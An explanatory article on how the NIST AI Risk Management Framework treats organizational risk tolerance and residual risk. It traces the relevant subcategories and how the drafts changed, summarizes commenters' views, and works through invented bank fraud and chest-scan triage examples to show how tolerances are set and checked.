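# Organizational risk tolerance and residual risk documentation in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

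## The framework and the terms it uses for risk

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the US government's voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST has no regulatory power over AI companies, so it cannot license an AI system, order a developer to withdraw one, or fine a company that ignores the framework.

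Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency meant it to suit organizations of any size, in any sector, for any use of AI. The framework has no legal force. Patrice Williams-Lindo, a management consultant, told News From The States that companies often turn to it for common language and standards because there are no federal AI regulations.

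Organizations that use the framework should decide how much risk from an AI system they are ready to bear, which NIST calls their risk tolerance. They should also document residual risk, the risk that remains after they have taken the steps they planned to address it. NIST leaves the acceptable level of both to each organization because it believes the right level depends on context. People outside the organization bear much of the residual risk it accepts.

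### The four functions, the Playbook and the profiles

The framework has two parts. Part 1 covers how to think about AI risk and what makes an AI system trustworthy. Part 2, the Core, lists outcomes that an organization should reach. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups these outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI system that spots suspicious payments and freezes the accounts involved. Under Govern, the bank sets up the policies, roles and lines of responsibility that apply to all its AI systems, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks. Under Map, it works out what this system is for, who will use it, whom it could hurt, and how likely and severe the harm would be. By the end of Map, the bank should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the system's accuracy,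 safety, security, privacy, bias and more, before the system goes live and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it decides whether deployment should proceed, ranks the risks it has found, responds to the serious ones, and plans how to monitor the system and switch it off.

NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then Map, but the order is not fixed, and the bank should return to each function as circumstances change.

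Each function is divided into categories, which are divided into numbered subcategories. There are 72 subcategories: 19 in Govern, 18 in Map, 22 in Measure and 13 in Manage. Each describes a completed outcome in a sentence or two. MAP 1.5, the central subcategory on risk tolerance, reads in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The Core gives no further guidance on how to do this. NIST stresses that the Core is not a checklist, and an organization may apply only some of the categories and subcategories.

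The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, offers more practical advice, with suggested actions for every subcategory. It is also voluntary, and NIST says organizations can borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as suit them.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular purpose. In a fact sheet, NIST (2025) distinguishes use-case profiles, written for an activity such as hiring, from temporal profiles, which describe how an organization manages AI risk today and how it wants to manage it in future. Anyone can write a profile. NIST released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

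### Where the framework stands

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it in response to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan, published in July, directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The subcategories on risk tolerance and residual risk contain none of the three subjects that the White House told NIST to remove. In the Core, the instruction most obviously affects GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, and MAP 1.2, which asks for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. NIST could still change more than the plan requires, and the numbering may change if NIST removes GOVERN 3. No revised draft had appeared by early December 2026, and the Playbook will stay unchanged until the new framework is ready.

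Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" but does not change the legal definition. Recent NIST documents therefore use "SI".

### Risk, tolerance and what remains

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of Part 1, defines risk in terms of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. For a harmful event, the consequences are measured by the magnitude of the harm. NIST adapted this definition from ISO 31000, the risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and from a circular of the White House Office of Management and Budget. Harm includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as to the organization itself.

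The simplest way to combine likelihood and harm is to multiply them. Say the bank estimates a 2% chance each year of a fault that wrongly freezes a large batch of accounts, and puts the total harm from such a fault at $500,000. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year.

However, multiplication can give very different risks the same score. A one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster also comes to $10,000 a year, but few people would treat the two risks as equal. NIST calls risk a "composite measure" but doesn't specify how to combine probability and consequences, so an organization may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or skip the arithmetic and rate risks as low, medium or high.

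The estimates may also be poor. NIST lists several reasons: the field has no agreed and reliable metrics for many AI risks, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and some systems are too opaque to assess well. It adds that a failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low.

Several related terms build on this definition, but only some of them come from NIST. The bank's figures are invented and continue the same example.

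| Term | Meaning | Where the definition comes from | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The broad kind and amount of risk an organization is willing to take | Enterprise risk practice; absent from both *Framing Risk* and the Core | The board will accept some errors in fraud control to stop more fraud |
| Risk tolerance | Readiness to bear risk in order to achieve objectives | NIST, adapted from ISO Guide 73 | Up to $5,000 of expected harm a year from this system |
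| Risk threshold | A stated level of risk that triggers a set response | General risk practice; absent from both *Framing Risk* and the Core | Above $20,000 a year, the bank switches the system off |
| Risk treatment | What an organization does about a risk | General sense from ISO; NIST describes it more narrowly | Staff check every freeze before it takes effect, cutting the yearly chance of the fault to 0.5% |
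| Residual risk | Risk that remains after treatment | NIST, quoting ISO Guide 73 | 0.005 × $500,000 = $2,500 a year |

ISO Guide 73, which supplies two of these definitions, is ISO's vocabulary of risk management. "Appetite" is a term from enterprise risk management, the practice of giving an organization's leaders a combined view of all its risks, whether financial, legal or technical. In that practice, a board usually states its appetite in general terms, and managers turn it into tolerances specific enough to check a system against. For example, an engineer deciding whether a model is ready can use a figure of $5,000 a year, but not a
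statement such as "We accept some errors in fraud control."

NIST also uses this vocabulary outside the AI RMF. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft on fitting technology risks into an enterprise-wide view of risk, lists "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" among its keywords. The accompanying bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026), includes super intelligence among the fields the draft covers, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. It recommends describing risks in these fields in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. The AI RMF similarly advises organizations to build AI risk management into their wider enterprise strategy, so a company that already has a statement of risk appetite would normally derive its AI tolerances from it.

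Tolerance and threshold are closer in meaning, but the difference affects whether the framework can constrain anyone. A tolerance is an amount of risk, while a threshold also specifies what the organization will do if risk exceeds that amount, such as stopping. An organization can document a tolerance, as MAP 1.5 asks, without committing to any particular step if a system exceeds it. The nearest thing to a threshold in the Core is MEASURE 2.6, under which a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" at deployment. In that one subcategory, the tolerance functions as a threshold, but the organization sets it and can later change it.

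In the Core, NIST writes that risk treatment "comprises plans to respond to, recover from, and communicate about incidents or events", which seems to cover only what happens after something goes wrong. The usual meaning is wider and includes steps that make the harm less likely, such as the bank's staff checks. MANAGE 1.3 is closer to that usual meaning. Its options for responding to a serious risk are mitigating it, transferring it (through insurance, for example), avoiding it by not doing the risky thing, or accepting it. Accepting a risk leaves all of it in place, so an organization that accepts every risk has the same residual risk as one that never assessed its risks, although it has made a decision about them. MANAGE 1.4 gives a second definition of residual risk, worded slightly differently from ISO's.

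### Who sets the tolerance and who bears the harm

An AI system usually involves several groups of people. A developer trains a model. A deployer, which may be a different company, uses the model for a particular purpose, sometimes after a software vendor has built a product around it. End users operate the resulting system, and its outputs affect people who may never use it or know that it exists. In the bank's case, the developer is an AI company, the deployer is the bank, the end users are its fraud department staff, and the affected person is a customer whose card stops working.

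NIST acknowledges that a developer often does not know how its customers will use a model. A deployer may not realize that its use creates risks the developer never considered. The two may also measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods. In response, NIST says that everyone involved shares responsibility for making the system fit for its purpose.

How to divide that responsibility is still unsettled. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on handling AI incidents, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the tasks for future work.

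The definition of tolerance as readiness to *bear* a risk in pursuit of one's objectives fits best when the party with the objectives also suffers the harm, as when a company bets its own money on a new product. It fits the bank only partly, because customers would suffer some of the harm. Suppose that of the $500,000 of harm from a mass freeze, $100,000 would fall on the bank as compensation and lost business, and $400,000 on customers who miss rent payments or cannot pay their staff. If the bank counts all the harm, the untreated risk is $10,000 a year, twice its tolerance, and it has to do something. If it counts only its own losses, the risk is $2,000 a year, well within its tolerance, and it can switch the system on without any staff checks.

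NIST's definition of risk supports the first calculation, since it includes harm to individuals and communities. MAP 5.1 supports it too, because it has the organization document the likelihood and magnitude of every impact it identifies, on anyone. NIST also states in *Framing Risk* that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". A bank that left out harm to its customers would therefore be using the framework badly, but it would not be breaking any rule. An outsider who saw only the $5,000 figure could not tell which calculation the bank had used.

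Customers and other outsiders can comment and complain, but the organization decides how much risk is tolerable. Several subcategories call for feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and MEASURE 3.3 provides for a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. Under MEASURE 1.3, organizations consult affected communities about their assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a bank with a high tolerance for risk to its customers may also conclude that it has little need to ask them.

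## Why NIST left the acceptable level of risk to each organization

NIST explains its position under the heading "Risk Tolerance" in the chapter *Framing Risk* (section 1.2.2 in the PDF, 1.1.2 in the web version). Several subcategories in the Core refer to an organization's risk tolerance, and this is the only part of the framework's main text in which NIST discusses where that tolerance should come from.

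### The passage on risk tolerance

NIST writes that organizations can use the AI Risk Management Framework to prioritize risks, but that the framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance. According to NIST, the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application and the use. Legal and regulatory requirements can influence a tolerance, and so can policies and norms from system owners, organizations, industries, communities and policy makers. Tolerances will probably change as AI systems, policies and norms change, and they may differ between organizations because priorities and resources differ.

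NIST describes risk tolerance as varying with an organization's resources, without saying whether a company short of money may expose people to more risk. It also refers to the level of risk acceptable "to organizations or society" without discussing what should happen when the two disagree. For example, a bank might accept a fraud system that its customers would reject if asked.

In the second paragraph, NIST says it expects businesses, governments, academics and civil society to keep developing and debating ways to weigh harms and costs against benefits. It then admits that, as long as organizations lack a settled way to specify their tolerances, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts, which it doesn't name. This is a significant limit on a framework that NIST designed for every use of AI.

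In the third paragraph, NIST says it intends the framework to supplement an organization's existing risk practices, which should align with laws, regulations and norms. Organizations should follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria, tolerance and response. Some sectors already have definitions of harm or requirements for documentation, reporting and disclosure. Within a sector, risk management may also depend on guidelines for particular applications. Where no established guidelines exist, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". They can then use the framework to manage their risks and document the process.

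Together, these sentences rank law and regulation first, then the guidelines of a sector or profession, then the organization's own judgment. Suppose a regulator required banks to have a person review every frozen account within a day. The bank would have to comply whatever its risk tolerance. If a banking association also advised its members to keep wrongful freezes below one in 10,000 accounts a year, the bank should follow that too, under NIST's passage. The bank's own figure of $5,000 a year would settle the matter only if neither the requirement nor the advice existed.

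The order is loose. NIST puts regulations and guidelines in the same sentence, so the priority of law is mostly implied, although a guideline can't override a law. NIST's list of possible sources for guidelines also includes "organizational" requirements, so a company could treat a policy it wrote last year as an existing guideline and never ask whether its risk tolerance is reasonable.

NIST does not define "reasonable", give an example of a reasonable tolerance, or name anyone who should judge one. A second bank could buy the same fraud system and set its tolerance at $50,000 a year, ten times the first bank's, and a reader could not tell from the passage which bank was being unreasonable. Other parts of the chapter rule out some extremes but leave a wide range between them. A tolerance that ignored harm to customers would conflict with NIST's definition of risk, and one that allowed for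 catastrophe would conflict with a later sentence that calls for development to stop where catastrophic risks are present.

The word "reasonable" also matters most where it is hardest to apply. An AI system for a new purpose is unlikely to be covered by a specific law or sector guideline, and nobody will have much experience weighing its harms and benefits. Organizations therefore have the most freedom to set their own tolerance in roughly the situations where NIST is least confident that a framework will work.

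### NIST's stated reasons

NIST never fully argues for letting each organization set its own acceptable level of risk. Its reasons appear in version 1.0 as statements that risk tolerance depends on the use, changes over time, and differs between organizations, and that the methods for setting it are unsettled. NIST had made the connection more explicit in March 2022, in the first of two drafts it published for comment. After stating that tolerance depends on context and use, it wrote, "Therefore, risk thresholds should be set through policies and norms". It also called choosing an accuracy threshold that matches acceptable risk "fundamental to AI risk management" and highly dependent on context.

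The acceptable error rate depends on context. A 5% error rate is a nuisance in a system that recommends films but could be deadly in one that looks for tumors. A limit on risk already accounts for much of this difference, because NIST defines risk by the size of the harm as well as its probability. But such a limit doesn't account for differences in benefit. A patient may accept a danger from a treatment for a fatal disease that nobody would accept from a film recommender. This is a good reason to set different acceptable levels of risk for different uses, and NIST could in principle have recommended these levels through its use-case profiles.

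Change over time is a weaker reason. Any recommended level would need revision, but Congress told NIST to update the framework periodically anyway. The differences between organizations matter most when each organization bears its own losses, and much less when the losses fall on outsiders. A customer who misses a rent payment because a bank froze their account is no better off if the bank is small than if it is large.

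The most convincing of the stated reasons is that AI risk measurement is unsettled. If the field has no agreed way to measure a risk, a national limit on it would be arbitrary, and companies could meet the limit by choosing a convenient metric. An organization that sets its own tolerance faces the same difficulty, though. The bank knows its customers and payments better than NIST does, but it probably knows less about how to test an AI system.

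### The 2020 statute and other inferred reasons

NIST may also have left the acceptable level of risk to each organization because Congress asked for a voluntary framework and because NIST is not a regulator. Both explanations are inferences, since NIST gives neither reason in its passage on risk tolerance, and the wording of the law only partly supports them.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021. According to the official US Code text on GovInfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Act created section 278h-1 on NIST's AI work. In subsection (c), as reproduced on FindLaw, Congress directs NIST to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework must identify standards, guidelines, best practices and methods for developing trustworthy systems,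 assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It must also establish common definitions, provide case studies, align with international standards "as appropriate", and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices.

Congress included one ban on prescription, which is that the framework may not prescribe or require the use of "specific information or communications technology products or services". This stops NIST from steering organizations toward a particular vendor. The ban does not cover levels of risk, and the subsection never mentions tolerances or thresholds.

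Congress left NIST free to recommend an acceptable level of risk or to leave it open. A voluntary guide can contain numbers. The federal government's dietary guidelines, for example, recommend a daily limit on sodium, with no penalty for people who exceed it. NIST's lack of regulatory power explains why it could not enforce a maximum level of risk, but not why it didn't suggest one.

NIST's own design aims probably had more influence than the statute. The *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 2021) lists "voluntary, and non-prescriptive" among the attributes of the planned framework. NIST wanted a catalog of outcomes and approaches that organizations could use as they chose, rather than uniform requirements. NIST says it based the list on input from prospective users, gathered through a public request for information and a workshop. It had therefore committed to a non-prescriptive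 framework before it published any text on tolerance.

NIST's drafting process may also have favored leaving the level of risk to each organization. The executive summary of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists three workshops, public comments on the concept paper and both drafts, and many small meetings, and NIST aimed for consensus throughout. Companies, researchers and civil liberties groups could agree much more easily that an organization should decide how much risk it will tolerate than on a specific amount. The framework is also voluntary, and a strict limit might have discouraged some companies from adopting it. Both explanations are plausible, but NIST does not give either as its reason.

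### How the passage changed between drafts

The refusal to set a level stayed the same from the first draft to the last, while much of the text around it changed.

| Version | Heading | On the level of risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, December 2021 (NIST) | None | No mention of tolerances or thresholds | Not addressed |
| Initial draft, March 2022 (NIST) | Risk Thresholds | No thresholds prescribed; some systems may carry unacceptable risk | System owners, organizations, industries, communities or regulators |
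| Second draft, August 2022 (NIST) | Risk Tolerance | No tolerance prescribed; "reasonable" appears for the first time | The organization, where law, regulation and norms prescribe nothing |
| Version 1.0, January 2023 (NIST) | Risk Tolerance | No tolerance prescribed; "reasonable" stays | The organization, where no established guidelines exist |

The most important change came between March and August 2022. In March, NIST defined thresholds as values that set "concrete decision points and operational limits" and trigger a response, action or escalation. A threshold could be technical, such as an error rate, or reflect a social or legal norm, such as how much transparency people expect. NIST added that thresholds can show where a system's risks are unacceptable, and that the question then is whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system at all.

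By August, NIST had removed the definition of a threshold and the sentences on unacceptable systems from this section. It now defined tolerance as "readiness or appetite" to bear risk, a definition adapted from ISO Guide 73. *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (FedScoop, 2022) reported that NIST had simplified the section on how organizations set their thresholds. The new version also required less of organizations. Under the August draft, a bank needed only to choose a figure, whereas under the March draft it would also have decided what would happen if the system passed that figure, such as switching the system off at $20,000 a year.

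The August draft also gave people outside the organization less say over risk tolerance. In the March draft, regulators could set thresholds, and NIST noted that they often act on behalf of individuals or societies. In the August draft, the organization had its own tolerance, which communities and policy makers could "influence". NIST kept that wording in version 1.0.

NIST gave no reason for the change in its notes to reviewers, but comments on the March draft suggest one. NIST had written that people sometimes call risk thresholds "Key Risk Indicators", and at least two commenters objected. Chris McClean of Avanade, a technology consulting company, explained the difference in notes on the draft, using the example of a customer service chatbot. The risk is that the chatbot angers customers. An indicator would be the number of customers who ask for a human each day, and the threshold might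 be 20, at which point a manager starts a review. MITRE (2022), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, made the same objection and proposed a new heading, "Risk Factors, Thresholds, and Values", and a rewritten definition.

Both wanted NIST to define thresholds more carefully, and neither asked NIST to remove them. NIST may have dropped the definition because that was the easiest way to end the confusion, but doing so also removed the part of the March draft that tied a level of risk to an action.

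The changes in January 2023 were smaller, and some made the passage firmer. Version 1.0 says organizations "should" define a reasonable tolerance, whereas the August text said the framework "equips" them to define one. NIST also added an instruction to follow existing regulations and guidelines on tolerance. It dropped "or appetite", which had blurred two terms that risk managers usually keep apart, and moved the sentence about ceasing development to the next passage, on prioritizing risks.

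### What commenters asked for

Many people commented on NIST's drafts, and some commented on every one, including UC Berkeley researchers, whose comments include *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 2nd Draft and Initial Draft Playbook*. Of those who directly addressed the level of risk, advisers to companies and agencies mostly wanted help setting their own level, while policy and civil liberties groups were more concerned about systems that nobody should deploy.

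MITRE accepted that NIST would not prescribe thresholds, and suggested extending the disclaimer to the risk factors behind them. It wanted leaders and business owners added to the list of people who set thresholds, because they answer for the operations that an AI system is supposed to improve. MITRE also argued that organizations need policies stating how much risk their staff can or should assume, and which leaders are responsible for assuming it. NIST did not add either point to the passage.

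McClean returned to the subject in notes on NIST's August draft. He read the sentence about contexts where a framework is "not yet readily applicable" as suggesting that organizations without a risk tolerance might not benefit from the framework. He thought it would be more helpful to give them simple guidance on setting a tolerance they could revisit as they applied the framework. NIST kept the sentence almost word for word and included no such guidance in the final passage.

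The Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), a Washington think tank, found that the March draft contained no criteria for evaluating an AI system's risks or for deciding when a risk was too harmful to a person or to society. It compared the draft with the European Union's proposed AI Act, which defined categories of risk and prohibited some systems. Critics feared that the EU approach would discourage developers from innovating, while supporters expected it to leave only safe uses whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. NIST's approach gave developers more freedom, but the think tank warned that organizations might not evaluate their risks effectively with the framework alone. It recommended a compromise between the two approaches.

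The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, wanted the August draft to include more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system, including how to consider alternatives that don't use AI. It also asked NIST to address competing incentives, since some organizations want profits and people in an unequal society differ in how much risk they tolerate. A company that earns money from a system has a reason to accept its risks that the people exposed to them may not share.

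NIST partly concedes the point about incentives elsewhere in *Framing Risk*, where it says that organizations need the right accountability mechanisms and incentive structures for effective risk management, and that using the framework alone will not provide them. The passage on tolerance, however, attributes differences between organizations to "priorities and resource considerations" and does not mention profit.

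### The precedents: the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO 31000

NIST followed an existing model for the framework. In the concept paper, NIST compared the planned framework's structure to those of its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, and its Privacy Framework. It also cited ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, on how to identify and analyze risks.

Neither the Cybersecurity Framework nor ISO 31000 sets an acceptable level of risk. One outcome in version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST released in 2024, is that organizations establish and maintain statements of their risk appetite and tolerance. ISO 31000 has each organization specify the amount and type of risk it may or may not take relative to its objectives. Witte's 2026 draft, which aligns technology risk management with version 2.0, similarly relies on senior leadership for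 oversight and resources.

The cybersecurity precedent is a good reason to let each organization set its own acceptable level of risk, because a company that already has a committee to set its cyber risk tolerance can make the same committee responsible for AI without learning a new system. The precedent also fits the statute better than the word "voluntary" does. Congress told NIST to align the framework with international standards where appropriate and to incorporate industry best practices, and the standard practice in general risk management is for each organization to choose its own level.

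However, the precedent shows only that the practice is common, not that organizations choose levels that the people exposed to the risk would accept. In his notes on NIST's March draft, McClean pointed out that enterprise risk programs exist to identify risks to the enterprise. He warned that a company that enters its AI risks in an existing risk register will most likely record only the effects on itself and ignore those on people and society. The bank would make this mistake if it counted its own $2,000 of expected losses and left out its customers' $8,000. A data breach also harms customers, so cybersecurity has the same weakness and the precedent cannot resolve this objection.

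Other models also let organizations decide how much risk is acceptable, but combine this with approval by a senior official or outside review. In the "Authorize" step of NIST's older Risk Management Framework, which federal agencies use for their information systems, a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before a system goes into operation. MITRE urged NIST to build its AI guidance on that framework, arguing that AI systems share nearly all their risks with other digital systems, but NIST wrote a separate framework. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable, but regulators then review many of the devices.

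The AI RMF does not even have tiers like those in its closest model, the Cybersecurity Framework. Organizations can use that framework's four tiers to describe how rigorous their risk management is. The tiers don't specify how much risk is acceptable, but they give an organization something to compare itself with. NIST planned similar tiers for AI in the concept paper, left them out of the March 2022 draft while it asked whether anyone wanted them, and published version 1.0 without them.

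## How an organization sets a risk tolerance and applies it

NIST covers setting and applying a risk tolerance in several subcategories of the Core. First, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the organization sets and documents its tolerance. It then uses the tolerance to decide how much risk management to do, which errors to study and whom to consult. Finally, it checks that the system's residual risk stays within the tolerance.

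An invented example shows how this could work. A company sells hospitals an AI model that flags urgent findings in chest scans, such as a collapsed lung, so that radiologists look at those scans first. The hospitals run 100,000 scans a year through the model. When it misses an urgent finding, the scan waits in the ordinary queue, and a few of these patients die or suffer lasting injury because of the delay. The supplier counts each such case as one serious harm and sets a tolerance with two parts:

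- at most 20 expected serious harms a year, and
- at most a 5% chance, in any year, of more than 50 serious harms.

The process starts with the supplier's executives, who take responsibility under GOVERN 2.3 for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. NIST says that an organization's governing authorities can set the policies that direct its risk tolerance, and that managers then align technical work with those policies. NIST doesn't specify who must approve the tolerance itself. The chief executive could therefore approve the model's release without seeing the figure of 20, although it is hard to take responsibility for a risk without knowing how large it may be.

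### From a broad appetite to a measurable limit

The supplier's board might begin with a statement of risk appetite: "We accept some missed findings so that doctors can treat most urgent patients sooner, but we will not accept a mass failure." The two-part tolerance makes this statement measurable by quantifying "some missed findings" with the limit of 20 and "mass failure" with the limit on years with more than 50 harms.

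NIST's enterprise risk publications contain tools for this step. The first draft of Special Publication (SP) 800-221 (NIST, 2022), the guide that Witte's October 2026 draft revises, lists appetite and tolerance statements, business impact analysis, risk registers and key risk indicators. These tools are meant for all technology risks, including those of AI.

A business impact analysis examines what would happen if a system or process failed. Suppose the supplier's analysis finds that, without the model, about 60 patients a year would suffer serious harm while their scans waited in the queue. This gives the supplier a baseline, which NIST says is necessary for AI systems that augment or replace human work. A limit of 20 would cut the harm by two-thirds, and a year with 50 harms would still be slightly better than the baseline. Outsiders can examine this reason for the limit, but it doesn't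 prove that 20 is the right number, since a stricter supplier could choose 10.

A risk register lists what could go wrong, with an estimate of the likelihood and impact of each event. One entry might be that a manufacturer updates its scanners' software, the images change slightly, and the model starts missing findings at every hospital that uses those scanners. A NIST draft on estimating cybersecurity risk (2025) describes building such scenarios from threats and weaknesses, and gives examples of risk appetite and tolerance.

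A key risk indicator is a measurement that gives early warning. Serious harms can take months to detect, so the supplier might instead count the urgent findings that radiologists discover each month in scans the model did not flag. A sudden rise would prompt an investigation before the year's harms were known.

The October 2026 draft of SP 800-221 is mostly about connecting this work to decisions by an organization's top leaders. Witte proposes that risk registers for individual technologies feed into an enterprise risk profile, a summary of the organization's most important risks. NIST recommends the same practice in its cybersecurity guidance. Combining the registers can reveal a risk that no single register shows. If the supplier sold five products, each with a 5% yearly chance of a mass failure, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵,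 or about 23%. Each product team could be within its limit even though the company as a whole could expect a mass failure about once every four years.

According to NIST, the draft also updates the guidance on risk capacity and recognizes several ways to quantify risk, both within one field and across fields. Risk capacity usually means the largest loss an organization could absorb and still survive. It is a poor guide to how much harm patients should bear, because a well-insured supplier could survive a year in which hundreds of patients were injured. The draft favors financial, mission and reputational terms, but if the supplier converted 20 serious harms into expected legal costs, its executives might lose sight of the patients. It would do better to report the number of harms alongside the expected costs. The draft is open for comment until December 7, 2026, so its guidance may change.

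### Average years and bad years

The first part of the supplier's tolerance applies to the average over many years, which statisticians call the expected value. A supplier can meet it with a very uneven record, as long as enough good years offset the bad ones. The second part limits how often a very bad year may occur, but not the harm in ordinary years. Four hypothetical versions of the model show the difference between the two parts.

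| Serious harms | Expected harms a year | Yearly chance of more than 50 | At most 20 expected? | At most 5% chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 every year | 20 | Almost zero | Yes | Yes |
| About 30 every year | 30 | Below 0.1% | No | Yes |
| 10 in nine years out of ten, 110 in the other | 20 | 10% | Yes | No |
| 4 in 96 years out of 100, 400 in the other four | 19.84 | 4% | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows assume that missed findings are independent, as when the model overlooks an unusual case at one hospital and a faint shadow at another. Independent errors mostly even out over 100,000 scans. If the average is 20 harms a year, the chance of more than 50 in a year is less than one in 100 million. A supplier that faced only independent errors would therefore hardly need the second limit.

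It needs the second limit because some errors happen together. The third row could describe a model that usually works well but fails at many hospitals after a scanner update. The average is (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 110) = 20, the same as in the first row. A supplier that promised only to keep the average at 20 could sell either version, but the version in the third row would harm 110 people in one year out of ten.

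The fourth row passes both tests even though it includes years with 400 serious harms, because the second limit restricts how often harms exceed 50 but not by how much. A supplier that wanted to make such years rarer would need a third limit, such as at most a 0.1% yearly chance of more than 200 harms.

The tolerance also leaves open whether the limit should change as use of the model grows. Twenty harms in 100,000 scans is one in 5,000. If hospitals doubled their use of the model and its error rate stayed the same, the expected harms would double to 40. That would exceed a limit of 20 harms but meet a limit of one per 5,000 scans, even though twice as many people would be hurt. Either kind of limit can be reasonable, but the supplier has to choose one and record the choice.

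### What to write down

The MAP 1.5 entry in NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on the Map function, gives advice on setting and documenting a risk tolerance. An organization should consider sources of risk, including financial, safety and reputational risks, and levels of risk from negligible to critical. It should then set levels of tolerance for its AI systems and assign suitable oversight to each.

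NIST also suggests that an organization identify a "maximum allowable risk tolerance" above which it won't deploy a system, or will retire it early if it is already in use. NIST dropped the definition of this kind of threshold from the framework's main text in August 2022, and it appears here only as a voluntary suggestion.

The Playbook entry ends with four questions that organizations can answer in their records. The table paraphrases them, with answers the scan supplier might give.

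| NIST's question for MAP 1.5 | What the supplier might record |
|---|---|
| Which existing regulations and guidelines apply, and which did the organization follow in developing its tolerances? | The medical device rules that apply to the model, and any professional guidance on how quickly radiologists should read urgent scans |
| What criteria and assumptions did it use? | A serious harm is a death or lasting injury caused by a missed urgent finding; the limits assume 100,000 scans a year |
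| How did it identify the maximum allowable tolerance? | By comparison with 60 harms a year without the model; the supplier will not release the model, or will withdraw it, if either limit is exceeded |
| Which conditions and purposes count as "off-label"? | Scans of children, and any use in which no radiologist reads the scans the model leaves unflagged |

"Off-label" is a medical term for using a drug in a way its regulator has not approved. In the Playbook, it refers to using an AI system outside its intended purpose. The fourth question matters because a tolerance holds only for the use on which the supplier based its estimates. If a hospital stopped having radiologists read the unflagged scans, a finding the system missed would go unseen instead of being seen late, and the supplier's estimate of 20 harms would be far too low.

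Good answers to the four questions would explain a lot about how the supplier chose its limits. But the questions don't cover who approved those limits, when, or whether the people at risk had a say, so a supplier could answer every question fully even if it had set the tolerance the day before launch.

### How the tolerance affects the rest of the work

Once the supplier has a tolerance, GOVERN 1.3 calls for procedures for deciding from it how much risk management each system needs. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.3*, a web page that reproduces the Playbook's advice on this subcategory, describes a typical method. The organization estimates the impact and likelihood of each harm, combines them into a score, and places the score on a scale shared by all its AI systems. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green, or it can be based on simulations. In the most thorough programs, every model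 has a risk level.

The supplier would rate the scan model red and might require testing at several hospitals, monthly monitoring and an executive's approval for each new version. It would rate a tool that schedules staff meetings green and might review it briefly once a year. NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, recommends giving more oversight and resources to systems for which the organization has a lower risk tolerance.

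Tolerance also affects which errors the supplier studies. Under MAP 3.2, the supplier examines and documents the potential costs of errors, including non-monetary costs, "as connected to organizational risk tolerance". The Core doesn't explain the connection. One sensible interpretation is that the supplier should examine most closely the errors that could cause the system to exceed its limit, which here are missed urgent findings.

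The supplier has defined its tolerance in terms of serious harm, so the model's false alarms barely count toward it. They waste radiologists' time and frighten some patients, but rarely cause death or lasting injury. The supplier could neglect them and still be within both limits. An organization therefore needs to identify everything it wants to control before it chooses what its tolerance will count, and it may need a separate limit for lesser harms.

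MEASURE 1.3 covers who takes part in assessments. Regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, whatever the organization's risk tolerance. Only the wider consultation with users, outside specialists and affected communities depends on that tolerance. If the supplier had a low tolerance for deaths, it would have good reason to consult radiologists at its customers' hospitals and groups that represent patients. They might also tell the supplier that its definition of serious harm leaves out something important.

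In the last step, MEASURE 2.6, the supplier shows that the system is safe, that its residual risk is within the tolerance, and that it can fail safely. The supplier estimates the harm that remains after its safeguards and compares the result with both limits. A version that exceeds either one fails. To fail safely, the model might stop sorting scans and alert staff when it receives images unlike those it was built for, so that the hospital goes back to its old queue.

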